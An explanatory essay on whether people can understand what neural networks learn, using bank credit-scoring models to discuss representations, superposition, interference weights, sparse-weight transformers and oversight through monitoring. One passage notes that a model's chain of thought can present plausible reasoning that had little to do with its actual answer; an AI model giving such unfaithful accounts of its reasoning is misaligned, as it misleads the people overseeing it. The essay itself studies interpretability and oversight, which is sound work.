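# Can people understand what AI systems learn? Internal representations, interpretability and oversight in banking

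## What learned representations are and what it means to understand one

Machine learning is a way of making software in which people write a training procedure and a computer fits the details to data. The resulting systems, including the language models behind chat assistants, contain internal descriptions of their task that nobody wrote. Engineers call such a description a *representation*, meaning a pattern of numbers inside the system that stands for something about its input or task. Interpretability is the effort to work out what these patterns stand for and how they produce the system's outputs. This is difficult because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

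Banking is a useful place to study the problem. Banks have scored loan applicants with simple statistical models for decades, they must often legally give reasons for a refusal, and some now also run large neural networks on their customers' records.

### One loan application, scored two ways

Suppose an applicant earns 4,200 a month, has one mortgage, and uses 45% of the available credit on cards and personal credit lines. The applicant has paid a bill 30 to 59 days late once, and never later than that.

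A *scorecard* assesses the application by adding up points. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built one from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers for *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* It starts at 600 points and uses six characteristics.

| Characteristic | This applicant | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 4,200 | −2 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −14 |
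| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | +3 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | +6 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45% | 0 |
| Mortgages and other property loans | 1 | +3 |
| Score | | 600 − 4 = 596 |

A bank that lends at 600 and above would turn this applicant down. With a clean record instead of a late payment, the applicant would get +8 points rather than −14 and score 618. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment, so those 22 extra points would make the odds about 2.1 times as good.

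The −14 comes from two steps. In the data, people who later defaulted were about 2.4 times as likely as the others to have exactly one such late payment. The logarithm of that ratio, with a minus sign because it counts against the applicant, is −0.882, and credit analysts call it the *weight of evidence*. A logistic regression then fits one weight per characteristic, so that the weighted sum tracks the log-odds of repayment:

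$$\text{points} = \frac{20}{\ln 2} \times \text{weight} \times \text{weight of evidence}$$

The published points imply a weight of about 0.535 for this characteristic, and 28.9 × 0.535 × (−0.882) rounds to −14.

Those numbers came from the data, but people chose the characteristics and bands they apply to. Poretschkin and Naeven excluded age and number of dependents on ethical grounds. They set the income bands by hand, put missing incomes in a separate band and, with a few exceptions, required the points for each characteristic to move in one direction as risk rises.

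*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a neural network that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on over 100 million customers. Its main input is the raw list of a customer's transactions. Software turns each transaction into *tokens*, the units the network processes. One token shows whether money came in or went out, one places the amount in one of 21 bands, and three give the month, day and weekday. The remaining tokens are word fragments from the transaction's description. The network can process 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 160 transactions.

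During training, this part of the system forms whatever intermediate quantities it needs. Nobody programs it to count late payments or calculate how much of a credit limit is in use. But the production system also has a second branch, which takes in conventional inputs such as credit bureau scores, and a final stage merges the two branches.

### Inside the network

The larger version of nuFormer that Braithwaite and colleagues describe has 330 million adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. It turns each token into a list of 1,024 numbers and passes the lists through 24 *layers*. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the sequence, so that the list for a rent payment can pick up something from the salary that came in three days earlier. Then a small network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately. Both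 steps add their result to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Engineers call this design a *transformer*. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the network's *activations* at that layer. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations differ for every applicant. The last token is the only position with access to the whole history, and its list of numbers goes on to the stage that outputs a default risk.

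Training sets the parameters by *gradient descent*. They start out random. The network reads a stretch of transactions and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training code computes a loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Calculus then shows, for each parameter, which way to nudge it to make the loss smaller. The code nudges all of them a little,

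$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $\theta$ is the full set of parameters and $\eta$ the size of the step, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. A later round of training adapts the network to the question the bank cares about, which is whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months from now.

The loss function doesn't measure whether people can understand what a model learns. If an odd mixture of salary timing and supermarket spending predicts better than any concept credit analysts have a name for, gradient descent will push the model towards using that mixture.

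To find such a quantity among 1,024 numbers, researchers usually assume that a *feature*, a property the network tracks, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracked "money runs out before payday". A customer with activations (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a customer with (1, −0.5) would score 0.2. Neither activation alone represents the feature. In real networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and is then called *polysemantic*. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they acknowledge counterexamples.

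A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A *circuit* is the set of units and connections in the model that produces one behaviour.

A successful probe does not settle what the network represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) take up the philosopher Jerry Fodor's worry that correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. In a bank's network, an activation that rises with missed payments might rise just as reliably with a change of employer. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. Barez and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a feature, which must predict the presence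 of a concept and change the model's behaviour when altered.

All of this also applies to *language models*, which are transformers first trained to predict the next token of text. NuFormer is already close to being one, with bank transactions in place of prose. The largest language models are far bigger than nuFormer and handle almost any subject, so they might represent a much wider range of things. Many also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and gives people something to read that a credit network doesn't provide.

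A system that uses a network can be hard to understand even when its final formula is as simple as the scorecard's. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, describe a transformer that the financial company Revolut trained on payments, app use and messages by hiding tokens and having the network fill them in. In one use, the network's summary of a customer becomes the input to a logistic regression, the same formula the scorecard uses. But this input consists of hundreds of learned numbers without names, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from reading the regression's weights. Poretschkin and Naeven's five-level scale separates the two cases. It runs from fixed rules (level 0), through fitted parameters (1), selection among set options (2) and rules built from data (3), to systems where data shape the representation itself (4). They grade a whole system by its highest-level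 component, which puts their hand-built scorecard at level 1 and would put Revolut's network and regression together at level 4.

### Four things people call understanding

With a scorecard it hardly matters what "understanding the model" means, because the different meanings come as a package. With a network they separate.

Understanding a model can mean knowing what it will do. A bank can learn some of this through testing alone, without knowing how the model produces its scores. But tests cover a finite set of cases, and two models that agree on all of them may compute their answers differently and disagree on new cases.

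Knowing why the model gave one particular output is a separate matter. Even for the scorecard, the answer depends on what the applicant is compared with. If we look only at the applicant's own entries, the main reason for the 596 is the late payment, which is the largest negative entry. If we compare the applicant with the best available answer on each characteristic, the main reason is credit use. The applicant loses 22 points for the late payment (from +8 to −14) but 26 for credit use (from +26 to 0), because people who use less than a tenth of their limits get +26. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes a related point about explanations that compare a declined applicant with applicants who passed. The leading factor can depend on which passing applicants the analyst picks.

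Understanding a model may also mean knowing how it computes in general. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers can have every weight of an image-recognising network and calculate anything they like about it, yet still feel that they do not grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. In their view, researchers lack a compact description of how the network works. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network trained on a complicated world must itself contain much of that complexity. They accept that researchers may one day find a readable intermediate language for describing such networks.

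The last meaning is being able to change the model predictably. Raising the scorecard's −14 to −10 gives four more points to everyone with exactly one such late payment and changes nobody else's score. Changing one parameter of nuFormer could shift many customers' scores by amounts that nobody could work out without running the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates understanding from control for this reason, though it acknowledges that deeper understanding can enable control. Barez and colleagues caution that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can steer the behaviour it produces. Conversely, engineers often change networks by retraining them, without knowing which mechanisms they have altered.

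### Who an explanation is for, and where it comes from

People often use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes them by audience. Explainability is for ordinary people, especially those affected by a decision, and interpretability is for the theorists who study the system. A refused applicant wants a reason in plain words, while the bank's model testers may want to know what layer 12 of the model does, so an answer that satisfies one can be useless to the other.

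Chalmers also argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough even for the theorists. An AI system might represent that a demographic group often fails to get loans, and it matters greatly whether the system holds this as a fact about the world or as a goal.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A *readable-by-design model*, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after it has produced its output. Two widely used post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input pushed a given score up or down, but they do not describe the computation between the inputs and the score. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the output. A scorecard's faithfulness is rarely in doubt, because the explanation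 and the computation are the same sum. Explanations from SHAP and LIME may not be faithful. The same is true of a chain of thought, since a model can write plausible reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

### Oversight without full understanding

*Oversight* is the ability to detect that a system is going wrong, correct it, or stop it. It requires some knowledge of the system, but much less than one might expect.

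Bank supervisors have long dealt with models that their users don't fully understand. *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners, says that scoring models "are only good if users understand them completely". Yet many of the checks it describes don't require knowing how a model works. Banks compare forecasts with what borrowers later did, check that late payment becomes more common as scores get worse, track cases where staff overrode the score, and change the cut-off when losses drift. The chapter also calls for a review of the model's design, but it accepts that vendors sometimes refuse to disclose their formulas. In that case, a bank may rely on independent test reports if they are detailed enough to judge. Banks call these rules and routines *model risk management*.

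The same approach works on a neural network, where it can catch a fault without any knowledge of what the parameters do. Nubank uses automated *monitors*, systems that watch a model and raise alarms, to check every input field and totals such as transactions per customer. It also compares current records with stored snapshots of the same records. Braithwaite and colleagues report that this uncovered a fault in which early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases changed the timestamps of transactions, leaking information from the future into the data.

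Comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes reveals failures only after they have affected someone. At Nubank, the comparison always runs six months behind because default labels take that long to mature. Looking inside a model might give earlier warning, which is the main practical argument for trying. But understanding is not enough for oversight, because even an analyst who knows every line of the scorecard cannot oversee it without the authority to suspend it.

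### Three open questions

The first question is whether requiring a model to be readable makes it worse or more expensive. It may, if efficient networks pack their information in ways that people cannot follow. Theory can show when this must happen, given certain assumptions. Training experiments can measure the effect in particular networks, and tests on credit data can show whether it is large enough for a lender to notice.

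Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural human description, so a network could have concepts that people have no name for. Researchers can compare machine concepts with human ones to find out whether networks contain many of these, and run experiments to test whether people could learn them.

Another question is which tools help when mistakes are expensive. Inspecting trained models shows what the methods can find. Audits of models with a deliberately planted fault show how often investigators catch it, and trials of live monitors show what they miss. Surveys of banks show what they do, and supervisors' rules set out what they must do, but these practices may not be the ones that work.

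## The theory of why efficient codes are hard to read

The properties of a transaction history that help to predict default could easily outnumber the 1,024 activations that nuFormer has for each token at a layer. A network with too few activations can represent only the most useful properties, or it can fit in more through superposition, which gives them overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, a measurement along one property's direction also picks up some of the others.

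Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens in at least some trained networks. The networks they studied were small enough for them to inspect every weight.

### Squeezing many features into few numbers

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. The researchers choose the features, which nobody can do for a real network. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A high $S$ makes the inputs *sparse*, meaning that few features are active at once. Much real data is also sparse. For example, few customers' histories contain a payment to a casino or a bankruptcy lawyer.

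The network compresses $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ takes a reading along every feature's direction, the bias $b$ shifts each reading by a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training minimises

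$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance weight $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature is active on every input, the trained network gives the five most important features a dimension each and drops the other fifteen. With sparser inputs, it keeps more features. The less important features are the first to share dimensions, in pairs that point in opposite directions. As sparsity increases further, the more important features also share dimensions, and other arrangements replace the pairs. A version without the ReLU keeps only five features, however sparse the inputs are.

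The smallest possible case shows why sparsity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through two features that share a single number. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only the first feature, it gets the second wrong whenever the second is active, so the expected squared error is $p$. It can instead store the difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and use one ReLU to recover the first feature when $h$ is positive and another to recover the second when $h$ is negative. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, giving an expected error of $2p^2$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the expected error is 0.01 for storing one feature and 0.0002 for sharing, while at 50% the two errors are equal.

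### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features, A to E, share two dimensions and each is active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues' networks arrange the features' directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. No arrangement of five directions of length 1 in a plane has a smaller total squared overlap, though some others match it.

One feature produces a reading along another's direction equal to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 at 72° and −0.81 at 144°. The table applies a bias of −0.31 to every reading.

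| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A active: readings | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C active: readings | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and the bias cancels the two small positive ones, leaving only A. Its reading is 0.69 instead of 1, but the network can correct this by making all its directions about 20% longer and adjusting the bias to match.

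When A and C are both active, they mostly cancel because they lie 144° apart. Their sum points exactly at B, so the network outputs B, which is absent, and misses both A and C. When neighbours such as A and B are active together, the network recovers both. If all five features are equally active, they cancel completely, and no method of reading can distinguish that input from an empty one.

The pentagon works very well as a code for rare features but very badly for common ones, because common features coincide more often. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on about one input in 1,000, and the type of failure seen with A and C occurs on about one in 2,000. If each is active on 50% of inputs, two or more are active on 81%, and this type of failure occurs on 16%.

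The code is also hard to read one neuron at a time. If A points along the first activation, that activation responds to all five features, and the second responds to four of them. An analyst who checked which inputs activate each neuron would find a seemingly random mixture, even though the code has a regular structure.

Small changes in the data can also reorganise such a code abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the others moved towards it and left it less space. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the network dropped the rare feature.

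### How much fits, and what it takes to read it back

Two dimensions leave little room for five features. In high-dimensional spaces, almost all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A standard argument shows that $m$ dimensions have room for at least about $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with no two overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$. For 1,024 dimensions and an overlap of at most 0.3, roughly that of neighbours in the pentagon, this gives about ten billion directions, and doubling the number of dimensions squares that figure.

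That doesn't mean a network could use ten billion features at once. An overlap of 0.3 is harmless when one feature is active, but the unwanted contributions of twenty active features can add up to far more than the signal. Shi and colleagues therefore ask how wide a layer must be for someone to read the features back, and the answer depends on how they are read.

The simplest method is one fixed linear map, which applies the same weighted sums to every input. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues on the width this method needs to work to a set accuracy for every combination of $k$ active features out of $d$ candidates. The width grows almost as fast as $k^2$, but only with the logarithm of $d$. Doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the width, while going from a million candidates to a billion raises it by only about half. For each input, a slower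 method searches for a small set of features that would explain the activations. Under suitable conditions, it needs a width of order $k \log(d/k)$, which is nearly proportional to $k$.

These guarantees are for the worst case, and average performance can be much better. Even so, a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the property. In the example of two features sharing one number, no linear readout can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as they become rarer.

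All of these methods also assume that the reader knows the feature directions. A network's later layers adapt to the code during training, but an analyst starts with only the activations and weights and has to work out the directions from them. Shi and colleagues stress that a dictionary of directions can rebuild the activations accurately without being the one the network uses. This problem affects sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding the directions.

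Computing with packed features is more demanding than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of "both X and Y" combinations of stored features. With a fixed number of layers and fixed parameter precision, the number of combinations can grow at most about as fast as the square of the network's width. The exponential number of features a network can store is therefore a poor guide to how much it can compute with them.

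### Interference in the weights

Superposition also adds unwanted connections between features. The pentagon network needs only five connections, one to copy each feature to itself. But the matrix $W^\top W$ that links inputs to outputs has 25 entries, and the other twenty, the 0.31s and −0.81s, serve no purpose in the task. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products *interference weights*. They trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in the two were unrelated.

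In a more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights overlap in size with useful ones, so analysts cannot remove them by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary, but they suspect that this is the main obstacle to describing the circuits of a whole model rather than explaining one output at a time.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons. They then multiplied out the matrices to give each token, position and feature an explicit weight to everything it can directly influence. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights, over 100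 times as many as before.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model should predict "E". But the largest weight that runs directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths through the model outweigh it. An analyst who read the weights from the largest down would start with a connection that has no function. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest ones favour sensible continuations.

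To find out which weights are useful, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output and, for a sample, whether removing it makes predictions better or worse. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, which means the model gave the right token about 1% less probability on average. Deleting 85% raised the loss by 0.07, or about 7% less probability.

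In a random sample of 7,765 unpacked weights, 47.6% improved predictions on average, and tens of percent did so even if we count only statistically clear cases. This implies that tens of millions of useful unpacked weights remain for a model with only 2.9 million parameters. An analyst who kept only the most helpful weights, enough to preserve 90% of the estimated total benefit, would still have about eight million, or 2.43% of the unpacked weights.

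Unpacking this model gives units that people can name, but far too many connections to read. Turner and colleagues don't treat eight million as a minimum, and I wouldn't either. They think a better choice of units could shorten the description. For instance, one rule about words that end and words that begin might replace thousands of weights between individual tokens. Several of their features still respond to unrelated things.

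### Does efficient mean unreadable?

The theory explains why efficient networks can be hard to read, but it doesn't show that they must be, or that a readable model must perform worse.

Neurons can respond to several features even when the network has a separate dimension for each one. Suppose two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, but both are turned 45° away from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and turning the axes back gives one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough room for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and some common training pressures then keep them there. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition. Nobody has measured how much of the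 mixing in a large trained model comes from each cause.

Compression can also reveal structure. The pentagon's features are independent, but real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained toy networks on correlated features. When the networks had little room, or were penalized for large weights, they placed related features in clusters and rings. Similar arrangements have been found in language models, where the days of the week, for example, form a circle. Such a map can show a person relationships that a list of separate, perpendicular features would hide. But researchers who look for one direction per feature may count the same arrangement as a failure.

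The benefit of superposition also depends on which resource is scarce, because superposition saves width. Elhage and colleagues note that if a network used computation only for the neurons active on each input, it could give features their own neurons without extra computation, and superposition might stop being worthwhile. A 2026 experiment by Kong and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, fits this idea. It split neurons into more numerous, more sparsely connected ones without adding nonzero parameters. On logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose. Researchers have also trained language models with most weights set to zero, which tests more directly what models lose by being readable.

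A network gains from superposition, or overlapping directions, when few features are active at once. The same condition lets a search recover those features from a narrow layer. Finding the directions and then dealing with the number of connections are large practical difficulties, but they don't prove that people can't read efficient codes.

### Would a perfect reading help?

Even a complete list of features and connections might not let anyone understand a network if what it computes is complicated. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that this has already happened in one part of brain science.

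In the 1980s, researchers decoded intended arm movements from the motor cortex with a simple rule. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the predicted movement is the sum of those directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. The rule makes false assumptions but works surprisingly well. It is also easy to follow. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly left. A recurrent neural network later outperformed the best older decoders, but it doesn't show how firing relates to movement in a way people can follow as easily. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision. Older models predict how cells respond to dots and bars but fail on photographs and films, while neural networks predict responses to photographs and films well but are opaque.

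Chirimuuta borrows a test from physics, under which a model is intelligible if scientists can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. A credit scorecard passes easily, since anyone can see that a late payment lowers the score. Chirimuuta thinks better reverse engineering would not remove the trade-off. Even if researchers could write out the function that a trained network computes, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, so looking at it would not give them the same feel for its behaviour. Chirimuuta limits the claim to cases where the system under study is complicated and the model has to work outside controlled conditions.

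Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that there is no fundamental trade-off. They grant that accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that scientists use models only as a means to understand the brain. In their example, five factors produce some behaviour. Bob predicts it by adding up two quantities, and understands this model perfectly. Alice's model has five terms with different multipliers. She sometimes gets the sums wrong and always leaves out the fifth term, yet she predicts the behaviour better than Bob. They conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

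They also question whether an accurate network must stay complicated once someone has analysed it. Their best example is a group of curve detectors in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. The detectors involve more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers found that they could describe the algorithm in a few English sentences. They then rebuilt that part of the network by hand from their description.

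I think Crook and Kästner are right that Chirimuuta's argument doesn't establish a limit on what scientists can learn about the brain. But Alice, in the example, starts with five labelled terms, whereas someone analysing a trained network has to find the terms first. The curve detectors show that this is possible for one function in one network. Crook and Kästner themselves say it is an empirical question whether complex models deliver deeper understanding in practice.

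Their reply also helps a bank less than it helps a neuroscientist. A bank that wants to know why borrowers default may well learn more from partly understanding an accurate model than from fully understanding a poor one. But when it has to explain why it refused someone, it needs to explain the model's own computation, because the model made the decision. If an application was refused only because of Alice's fifth term, her explanation of the refusal would be wrong even if she understood defaults well in general.

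### From toy models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly specific to their set-up. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

One difficulty is that toy models start from a known list of features, which nobody has for a large model. Some of what a large model represents may not even fit such a list. Shi and colleagues describe quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions at once. Features are hard to count if researchers don't agree on what counts as one.

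Even in toy models, it's easy to misread what a network has learned. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function separately to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they inferred that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task's design had slightly mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared once they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a network to share its neurons among all 100 features, but only by penalising large errors more heavily than usual. Even when an efficient packed solution provably exists, ordinary training may not find it.

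Some evidence comes from real language models. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that if overlap between features limits performance, part of the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as a model gets wider. They measured a fall of about $1/m^{0.91}$ in open language models, which is close. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final step that turns activations into predictions, which, as Shi and colleagues note, leaves the layers in between unmeasured.

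A bank also can't use the theorems to decide how wide its network should be. Most of them describe how requirements grow as the number of features becomes very large, and the formulas can give absurd values at realistic sizes. One construction computes every pairwise combination of $d$ features with a width that grows as $(\log d)^8$. For a million features, that expression is about 25 billion, so it can't be used to estimate what fits in a layer of width 1,024.

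## What readable models cost in training experiments

The most direct way to measure what a network loses by being readable is to train one that has to be readable and compare it with an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformer language models on Python code and forced almost all of the models' weights to be exactly zero. A weight is a parameter that links one number in the network to another, so a zero weight is a missing connection. Ordinary networks are *dense*, with almost no zero weights.

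After each training step, the code keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Spreading one concept over many neurons leaves the model fewer connections for everything else, which discourages superposition.

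Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model must choose `.add` or `+=` depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the researchers prune the model to search for the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They prune *nodes*, which are single neurons or single channels that carry one number into or out of a layer, by freezing every node outside the circuit at its average activation. They then count the *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

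Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a sparse model that was worse at Python might have smaller circuits for that reason alone. Deleting only a circuit's few nodes also badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They picked circuits that looked simple.

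### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it. After `print("hello`, the model has to predict whether `")` or `')` comes next.

The circuit for this task uses an attention head, one of the units that carry out a transformer's attention step. The head multiplies a *query* from the current position by a *key* from each earlier position and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the earlier positions' *values*, weighted by those shares. Queries, keys and values are generally lists of numbers, but here each is a single number.

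The computation has two steps. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

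As a made-up example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at four other tokens. The quote gets a share of the attention equal to $e^5/(e^5+4) \approx 0.97$. If the quote's value is +1, the head outputs +0.97 and the model closes with a double quote, while a value of −1 gives −0.97 and a single quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 are not used for this task. Gao and colleagues think these edges are few enough that someone might trace the circuit without knowing in advance what to look for.

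### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The model's circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far, whereas a person would probably count the brackets that are still open. A second attention head checks whether the average is high enough for a double bracket.

An average depends on length, which suggests two ways to make the model fail. The table uses simplified numbers and a cut-off of 0.15.

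| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both failures in practice. The unpruned model closed long nested lists incorrectly, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A tester could have found this by trying long lists, but knowing the circuit gave a reason to try them. The shared failure doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since other mechanisms could also weaken as lists get longer.

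This circuit is less self-contained than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

### The price of sparse weights

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Developers can improve this trade-off by enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

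Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, a training run that costs $10,000 for a dense model would cost $1 million to $10 million for a sparse one.

Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the fast units mostly process zeros. The training method also wastes computation because it leaves many neurons that never activate. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce these inefficiencies but not eliminate them. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra space for wiring that can connect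 any number to any other.

The 100-to-1,000 figure therefore measures a particular method on particular chips, not how much more information a readable model has to store.

These models are also limited in size. Gao and colleagues could not keep theirs interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later. The OpenAI team does not expect to train the most capable models this way. It hopes to train models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look in them for patterns that recur in larger dense models.

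A sparse model might also help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then changed the quote type represented in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked nodes.

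### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Pruning a model to find small circuits may produce a circuit that does the task but doesn't play that role in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one task the advantage was small and appeared in only some of the sparse models.

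Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Learning this rule would not help a model predict real text. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get those sentences right by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's, but this shortcut fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits got almost none right.

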